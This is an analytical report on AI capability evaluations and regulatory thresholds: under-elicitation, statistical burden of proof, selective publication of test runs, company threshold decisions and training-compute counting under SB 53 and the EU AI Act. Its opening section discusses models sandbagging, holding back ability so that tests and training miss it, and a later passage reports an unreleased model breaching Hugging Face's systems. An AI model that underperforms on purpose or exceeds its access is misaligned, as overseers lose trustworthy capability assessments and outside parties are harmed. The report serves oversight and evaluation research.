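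The developer must also rule out that the model is performing below its ability. If the developer relies on prompting a helpful-only model, Redwood Research thinks it should list the possible causes of underperformance, such as sandbagging, a reluctance to do harm or a habit of imitating less capable humans. The developer then has to argue that the helpful-only training removed most of these causes and that the rest are unlikely.

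If sandbagging remains plausible, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works only if the model also holds back on the training examples, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, if a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests on the other five, a model that holds back on only one of the test tasks would never be penalised for it. Human graders also can't penalise weak work unless they can tell that the model could have done better, which becomes harder as models become more capable than the graders.

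Developers can test their elicitation methods on a model they have built to hide a known ability. Recovering the ability is fairly good evidence that the methods work. But an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one a model hides without being built to, and the test can't cover abilities that nobody has seen yet.

### How late a warning can come

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when tests give only a lower bound. They put danger on a single scale, where y is the AI system's true level and y* is the threshold. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Their model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate of k, the chance of missing a system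 that has crossed the threshold is

e^(−k(y − y*))

Testers miss about 14 per cent of systems that are one unit above the threshold when k is 2, and about 61 per cent when k is 0.5. The chance of a miss is highest just above the threshold, where the developer also has the strongest incentive to understate capability.

Bova and colleagues give an example with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and systems that become one unit more dangerous in each period. When testers detect the crossing, they do so half a period late on average with the more sensitive tests, and one and a half periods late with tests a quarter as sensitive. The researchers then suppose that sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests. The chance of never detecting the crossing is then about 10 per cent with the more sensitive tests and 40 per cent with the less sensitive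 ones.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for a real set of tests. Under-elicitation would reduce k because the model would fail tests it could pass. Bova and colleagues also expect competition to reduce k, since companies in a race put most of their resources into releasing products quickly.

### What a real attacker could do

A developer might object that all-out elicitation measures performance that no real user would achieve. Few criminals have staff like AISI's, and they don't have an examiner to tell them whether each answer is right. Some of McFadyen and colleagues' results support this objection. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it was not. When the researchers counted a model's first or last answer instead of its best, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

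The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack works. Trying repeatedly isn't expensive either. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, an attacker should expect to pay about $100 per success. Computing also gets cheaper and researchers publish better methods, so a feat that is unrealistic when a model is released may be routine a year later.

It therefore makes sense to test for the best performance that the relevant users could achieve, with some margin for improvement. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) takes roughly this approach. Signatories commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in each risk scenario and use the tools and scaffolds they expect ordinary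 users to have.

The Code also requires evaluation teams to have suitable expertise, enough computing for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. Teams must have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These standards are fairly demanding, but words such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" are open to interpretation.

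A low score can also help exempt a developer from the Code's requirement to bring in independent external evaluators. The exemption applies if a new model scores no higher than an earlier safe model on relevant lightweight benchmarks and meets several other conditions. The Code's elicitation rules cover those benchmarks too, and developers must allow a safety margin for measurement error, but a developer that wants the exemption still has a reason to limit its testing effort.

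### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' disclosures with the Code's elicitation rule. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported several methods. For example, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at its hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. OpenAI also reported using helpful-only versions and custom scaffolds, but did not say which tests it used them for. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no elicitation methods. They may have used some without reporting them, but without that information outsiders cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

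Even the more open companies leave out important details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared system cards with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and found that detailed elicitation conditions were poorly reported in all of them.

Stein-Perlman found that the published results mostly did not justify the companies' conclusions that their models were safe enough. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold, but did not explain why these results put o3 below it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but did not make clear which tests led to that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported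 Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison.

The mid-2025 review describes its examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. It found that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous in that area. A conclusion can be correct even when its explanation is missing. Later in 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry.

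## How companies decide that a threshold has not been reached

When a company describes a threshold in words, even accurate test scores do not determine whether a model has crossed it. Somebody has to choose which result would count as crossing, decide how to treat results close to it, and approve the conclusion.

### Turning a description into a test

A model reaches Anthropic's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Nobody can test that directly, so the company gives teams a related, harmless task and judges from their results whether the model has reached the threshold.

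Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was tested in such an exercise. In one task, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes these results, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the conclusion but asked what higher number would have changed it.

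If a company sets a numerical threshold before testing, the result can prove it wrong, but a company that waits until afterwards can always choose a number slightly above the result. For example, it could set the threshold at 5 after a feasibility score of 3, then raise it to 7 when the next year's score is 5. The company may have a good reason to wait, since it may not know in advance which measure will be informative, but outsiders cannot tell whether it waited for that reason or for convenience.

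Tests can also become too easy to show whether a model has reached a threshold. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The most important evidence was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially senior staff. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to make the basis for this judgement clear to others. Daily experience is probably better evidence than a test on which the model scores near the maximum, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

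### Clearly below, or not clearly above

Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and repeated runs of the same test vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The company could treat the model as over the threshold only if it scores clearly above 50, or it could do so unless the model scores clearly below 50. If "clearly" means accepting a 5 per cent chance of error for a model exactly at the threshold, the margin is 1.645 × 3, or about 4.9 points. The cutoff is then about 54.9 under the first rule and about 45.1 under the second.

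The table compares these rules, including a simple rule with no margin, for a single run. It covers two models, with true scores of 52 and 47.

| The model avoids the duties if it scores | Chance that the 52 model avoids them | Chance that the 47 model gets them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| below 54.9 (not clearly above) | 84% | 0.4% |
| below 50 (no margin) | 25% | 16% |
| below 45.1 (clearly below) | 1% | 74% |

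With the same model and the same honest test, the chance of missing that the model has crossed the threshold ranges from 1 to 84 per cent, depending on the rule. The strict rule burdens developers of safe models, since it would impose duties on the 47 model about three times out of four.

A developer can reduce that cost by testing more. If it averages five independent runs, the margin shrinks to about 2.2 points, and the developer of the 47 model can show that the model is clearly below the threshold 72 per cent of the time instead of 26. Under the lenient rule, the same extra testing reduces the chance that the developer of the 52 model avoids the duties from 84 to 56 per cent. The burden of proof therefore also affects how much companies test, because uncertainty costs a company money when it has to show that a model is below the threshold, but saves it money when it has to act only on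 clear evidence of a crossing.

A statistical margin covers only random variation. If better tools would add 7 points to every run, the average of a thousand runs without those tools would still be 7 points too low.

### The lowest of five runs

The 52 model has about a 25 per cent chance of scoring below 50 in a single run. Suppose the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score. On average, the lowest of five such runs is 1.16 standard deviations below the true value:

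52 − 1.16 × 3 ≈ 48.5

A single run has a 74.75 per cent chance of scoring 50 or more, so the chance that at least one of the five runs falls below 50 is 1 − 0.7475^5, or about 77 per cent. The average of all five would fall below 50 only about 7 per cent of the time. The published figures would therefore mislead the reader even though they were accurate.

The developer does not have to plan this. Suppose the team accepts any score below 50 without checking the test for faults, but whenever the score is above 50, it looks for a fault, finds a plausible one and reruns the test. With up to five runs, it again has a 77 per cent chance of ending below the threshold. Each rerun might have a reasonable explanation in the log.

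Disclosing the number of runs removes most of the problem, because a reader who knows that 48.5 was the lowest of five scores can add the 3.5 points back. If the runs were set up identically, the average is the fairest summary, since the highest of five would be about 3.5 points too high. If the runs used different elicitation methods, the best method matters most, and the developer should repeat it and average the results.

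### Who approves the result, and under which rules

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then share the decision and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches anonymously. These checks make a dishonest conclusion harder to hide, but the chief executive who approves the report is also responsible for the company's sales.

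The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but the policy requires no waiting period. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

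A company can therefore change the standard while it is still assessing a model. Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security standard had to guard against. The change applied to safeguards, not the capability threshold, and the timing doesn't establish why the company made it. But it made the standard easier to meet shortly before a model needed to meet it. A company could avoid suspicion by judging each model under the version in force when testing began, and separately reporting what the result would have been under the new version.

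### Treating a model as over the threshold

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 put the burden of proof on the company. It could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were what Anthropic called "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That month, the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had not determined that the model had done so.

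The current policy has no general rule of this kind. Anthropic explains its judgement in each report and often says how sure it is. In September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the second weapons threshold, "with some uncertainty", and released the related Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Such uncertainty has no automatic consequence, and readers do not learn how much doubt would lead the company to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

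Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below a critical capability level, meant to flag that a model may reach that level before the next round of tests. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. The alert gives the company time to prepare, provided the gap between the two is larger than a model's likely improvement between tests. The company still decides how large that gap is and whether a model that has reached the alert threshold has also reached the critical level.

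In July 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Such a decision can require extra security and computing, as OpenAI's handling of Astra a year later shows. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but the stricter security rules applied anyway. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring used extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the activity being monitored.

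OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical for 25 days before concluding on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold. It released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Crossing the threshold delayed some of the work and made it more expensive but did not prevent the model's release, so OpenAI had less to gain from a low result than it would have under a permanent ban.

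### OpenAI's rewrite

Before Astra's status was settled, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework it was using to judge the model. On 18 August it gave as its reasons the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the planned changes a rewrite of the company's main security document.

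OpenAI wants the new framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment. Some of the duties would then apply earlier, when the company has fewer test results and bases more of its decisions on forecasts. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release. OpenAI has said that it needs to go beyond the April 2025 framework, but that still appears to be the latest published version.

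The announced changes move towards stricter rules, so the company is not loosening its standard to get a model through. But outsiders cannot yet tell how the new version will treat uncertain results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, argued that the sections on safeguards did not generally specify how much assurance those safeguards had to provide. Vague duties can be easier to satisfy, which gives a company less reason to avoid the threshold but also means that crossing it does less to protect the public.

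It is also unclear how OpenAI now staffs this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's filing and its system card

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the company's AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents and traces how the wording for investors had changed.

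Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. In it, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold. It wrote that it based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

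Both assessments can be true because the policy has two routes to the threshold. A model meets one of them if it could replace the company's research and engineering staff. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this, and METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The other route is based on the speed of progress across models. Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold in a given period, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two periods of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If progress were now at 1.8 times the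 normal rate and Anthropic expected 2.2 times with its next models, that expectation would meet the threshold even though no existing model had doubled the rate.

The word "expect" makes the policy more cautious. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions late. But forecasts are harder to check than test results. According to Zinner, the filing names no future models and gives no figure or date for the expected acceleration, and the company has kept some of its forecasts out of the public record.

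The company also had different incentives when writing the two documents. US securities law can make a company liable to investors if its prospectus leaves out an important fact, so omitting a threshold it believed it had met would have been risky. Investors may also like to hear that research is speeding up, which is another reason to disclose. A system card, by contrast, accompanies a product, and a finding that Mythos 5.2 itself had crossed the threshold would have made it a "highly capable" model, which could have triggered the policy's mandatory outside review.

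That burden was probably small, since Anthropic had already let outsiders review parts of its work and, under its policy, plans to produce an externally reviewed report if the company as a whole crosses a threshold. The case is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic slanted the system card to avoid duties. But it does reveal a gap in the policy. Review is mandatory when a risk report covers a highly capable model. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, so the requirement might not apply, although Anthropic could still carry out its plan.

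Mowshowitz rejects the system card's conclusion, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. That estimate is not clearly above or below 2. If Anthropic had to show that it was clearly below the threshold, it would have had difficulty even without forecasts. Its own August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

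Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A customer who read only the system card would have seen the more reassuring conclusion and a promise to publish more about acceleration soon.

### Arguing for an exemption in the EU

European law puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", it rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

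A provider might have a good case if it spent 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that turned out far weaker than the market leaders. Such cases should become more common, because the compute threshold is fixed while the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. A provider that had tested a strong model badly could make the same argument. To tell the two apart, the Commission would need to know how the provider elicited its scores and how many test runs it left out.

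The notification can be due well before training ends, so the provider's first arguments may rest on predicted scores for an unfinished model. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer, and it does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, and a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A provider that disagrees can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest. It must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a lower score on the same test would probably not be enough.

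## Counting training compute across divided runs

A provider needs the EU exemption only if its model has passed 10^25 FLOP, so it first has to count the model's training compute. Developers usually train a model in stages, sometimes starting from an older model or using a larger one as a teacher. Adding up the compute is easy once someone has decided which of these parts to include, but that decision can put the total above or below a threshold.

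### How the total builds up

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 26.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about

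6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.67 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The estimate of training compute for these models should use the number of active parameters. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but only 500 billion are active for each token, using the total would make the estimate four times too high.

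The developer can check the estimate against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reached. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would perform 8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days.

Outsiders have to guess most of these figures and may not even know which number format the developer used. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that older chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The same chips running for the same 116 days could therefore have performed 8 × 10^25 or 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

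Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning follows pretraining and teaches the model skills such as writing code, solving science problems and acting as a helpful assistant. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and further training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Both the attempts and the training use compute.

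Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model generates 17.1 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on a quarter of them. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the training takes another 1.3 × 10^25. This stage adds 3 × 10^25 to the 8 × 10^25 from pretraining, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Neither stage alone reaches California's threshold of 10^26, but the total exceeds it. If the developer left out the compute used to generate the attempts, the total would be about 9.3 × 10^25 and the model would appear to be below the threshold.

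A larger "teacher" model might also generate some of a smaller "student" model's training text, or the student might learn to imitate the teacher's answers, a method known as distillation. A teacher with 1 trillion active parameters would use about 10^25 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens for the student. Training the teacher might have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The student's total therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the compute for generating the text, training the teacher, both or neither.

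### What California and the EU include

SB 53 requires developers to add up the compute from all stages of training. The text reproduced by the California Department of Technology counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for later training has therefore trained a frontier model, even if months passed between the stages or it renamed the model.

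The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines for general-purpose models to training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count all computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model).

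For a distilled model, the EU total also includes the compute used to train the original "teacher" model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The post is discussing the lower threshold, which decides whether a model counts as general-purpose. The table applies the same method to the 10^25 threshold and leaves out the compute the teacher uses to generate outputs.

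| Model | Total under SB 53 (threshold 10^26) | Total under the EU guidelines (threshold 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of later training | 1.1 × 10^26, above | 1.1 × 10^26, above |
| Student trained with 5 × 10^25, teacher with 2 × 10^26 | Unclear: 5 × 10^25 (below) or 2.5 × 10^26 (above) | 2.5 × 10^26, above |
| Student trained with 5 × 10^24, same teacher | Unclear: 5 × 10^24 (below) or 2.05 × 10^26 (above) | 2.05 × 10^26, above |

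In the EU, counting the teacher's compute affects only the smaller student's status, because the larger student passes 10^25 FLOP on its own. In California, it could decide the status of both.

The two systems also differ in when officials learn the total training compute. An EU provider must send a notification within two weeks that includes its estimated compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so officials can ask about a stage missing from the estimate.

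SB 53 requires only a transparency report at deployment, not a similar notice. A "substantially modified" frontier model also needs a report, according to the National Law Review. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists the report's basic contents, such as intended uses, languages and terms of service, but not compute. A company that counts 9.3 × 10^25 operations for its model does not have to publish a report, so a mistake in the count could easily go unnoticed.

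### Teachers and borrowed models under SB 53

SB 53 does not mention teacher models. A student model that starts with fresh parameters and learns only from the teacher's answers is hard to call a modification of the teacher. The case for counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total is stronger if the developer made the student by removing parameters from the teacher. Curl (2025) argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the state may need to include teachers, because a student can rival its teacher after far less training.

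The answer matters less than the table suggests for a company that trained both models. The 2 × 10^26 teacher already makes the company a frontier developer, so the open question is whether the student needs its own transparency report. But if another company trained the teacher, the student's developer might not be covered by the law at all, and it may have no way to find out how much compute went into the teacher.

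Open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, raise a similar problem. Curl thinks the law's wording probably requires a company that fine-tunes such a model to count the compute used in its original pretraining. The company may not know that figure. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute used for its Qwen models. A full count could also cover businesses that lawmakers hardly had in mind. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively, and if the base model were large enough, Airbnb could technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. But if the count excluded the original training, a company could offer a highly capable model with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business.

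California considered another solution in SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model it already covered, according to the California State Assembly. A company that used 10^23 operations to fine-tune such a model for customer service would have been far below that threshold.

When a developer branches a training run, the project can use more compute than a threshold allows while each finished model stays below it. Suppose a developer pretrains one model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then trains one copy for coding and another for conversation, using 1.5 × 10^25 on each. The project used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, but only 9.5 × 10^25 went into each finished model. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute used to train that model, so on an ordinary reading neither copy crosses the 10^26 threshold.

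The California Department of Technology could recommend clearer definitions in its first review. Under the law, it should favour definitions that are simple to apply and let developers know early whether they are covered. Including teacher models in the compute total would make the law harder to evade, but would also complicate the calculation, especially when the teacher belongs to a competitor.

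### Claude models below 10^26

Outsiders knew little about how much compute Anthropic used until 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who works on the safety of the company's scaling, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that these included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some took considerably less than that amount. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, backslashN reports.

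McCandlish gave no totals by model. Nesov guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. He had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, and after the disclosure he tried to explain how the true figure could be a quarter of that. Even a careful outside estimate can therefore put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The clarification, as backslashN reports it, also leaves unclear whether Anthropic included synthetic data or teacher models, so its totals might be higher under the EU's method.

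In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major companies to follow soon, but warned that better training methods could keep some capable and risky models below the threshold. This happened with most of Anthropic's models in 2026. SB 53 does not count models below the threshold as frontier models, however capable they are. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

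The disclosure puts Anthropic at some disadvantage, because AI companies usually keep these figures from their competitors. It also helps Anthropic, because a company preparing to sell shares wants investors to know that it gets more out of its computing than its rivals do. McCandlish said Anthropic could not see other companies' data but believed its own training was more efficient.

### Efficiency or evasion

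Suppose a company needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model last year, and better methods can now produce an equally capable one with a third of that, or 10^26 FLOP. One more small improvement would put the new model below California's threshold. Nesov thinks that methods that became available in 2026 may have saved about this much compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also attributes a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute.

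A company understates its training compute only if its reported total leaves out computing that the rule includes. A company that trains an efficient model and counts all of the computing has reported accurately. So has a company that stops at 9.5 × 10^25 operations to avoid the legal duties, much like a French firm that really did stay at 49 employees.

A developer could support a claim of efficiency with experiments showing that the new method matches the old one's performance with less compute. The claim would be stronger if the new method saved just as much on models far from any threshold.

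If a company had divided a run to avoid a rule, its records would probably show signs of it. The training plan might describe one long run before the law passed and two separate ones afterwards, even though dividing the run made the work slower and more expensive. Staff might have mentioned the threshold in messages about the change. Saved copies of the model could show that a supposedly new run had started from the parameters of an earlier one. None of this would be conclusive alone, since plans change for many reasons, but a costly division with no technical purpose would be hard to explain.

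A list of compute totals for many models could also show whether they bunch just below 10^26. Several models at 9.8 or 9.9 × 10^25, with hardly any just above 10^26, would resemble the spike of French firms at 49 employees. McCandlish's statement that some Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 is weak evidence against such bunching at Anthropic.

There is no public evidence that a developer has divided a training run to avoid a rule. Curl warned that companies could get around SB 53 by distilling a large model or fine-tuning an open one, but he named no company that had done so. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use both techniques. A small distilled model is much cheaper to run than the large model it was trained from, and fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training a new one.

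### A threshold of 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its 10^26 FLOP threshold as a starting point, according to 凤凰网. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold ten times lower. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

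McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because more of its models would be covered. But Anthropic already tests its models and publishes system cards, so new duties of this kind would be less of a burden for it than for a company starting from nothing.

In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected to a bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. He warned that a 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

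He has a point about the compute threshold on its own. With the chips from the earlier example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per hour, that costs about $14 million, compared with about $140 million for 10^26. Many startups could afford the smaller run, and more will as computing gets cheaper. If outside testing and regular risk reports cost $2 million a year, they would add about 14 per cent to the cost of that run, but take only 0.4 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million.

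The size test in Anthropic's plan would exempt almost all of these startups. It would probably exempt Airbnb too, since it is based on revenue from AI rather than total revenue. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a bill that drops the size test or sets its threshold very low.

Exempting small companies is risky because a small company can train a dangerous model. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and new legislation may then be necessary. Lawmakers nevertheless narrowed the bill before passing it, excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*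 defends the result as clear and limited but says the definition of a frontier model needs improvement.

In November 2026, California published recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards were light for small developers and stricter for large ones, a company would gain less by staying just below any single threshold.

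The McCandlish disclosure makes a good case for lowering the threshold for large companies, since 10^26 FLOP misses most of the models that one leading developer released this year. Companies that sell in Europe would have little extra work, because they already have to count compute towards the 10^25 threshold there. But a lower threshold would not remain suitable indefinitely. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. Anthropic's plan allows for this by suggesting that a capability-based threshold may eventually make more sense.

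## Release labels, model versions and internal use

Some of California's duties apply only when a developer releases a model, even if the model is well above 10^26 FLOP. The developer decides whether a product is a new model, a preview, an update or an internal tool, and this choice can determine when a test or report is due. If a company finishes a model in March, uses it in-house and starts selling it in September, its public report is not due until September. This delay can occur even if all the company's recorded figures are accurate.

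### What counts as a release

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines deploying as giving an outside party access to use, change or copy the model, or to build it into other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

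A preview could fall on either side of that definition. Companies that receive a model to look for its faults are evaluating it, but using it to repair their own software is closer to ordinary use, even if they also send feedback. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic still published a system card for the model.

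The law does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, so the developer sets the test for its own reporting duty. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, and outsiders may never learn what test they use.

The New York and Illinois laws also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for both, so how California decides what counts as a new version may influence how New York and Illinois do.

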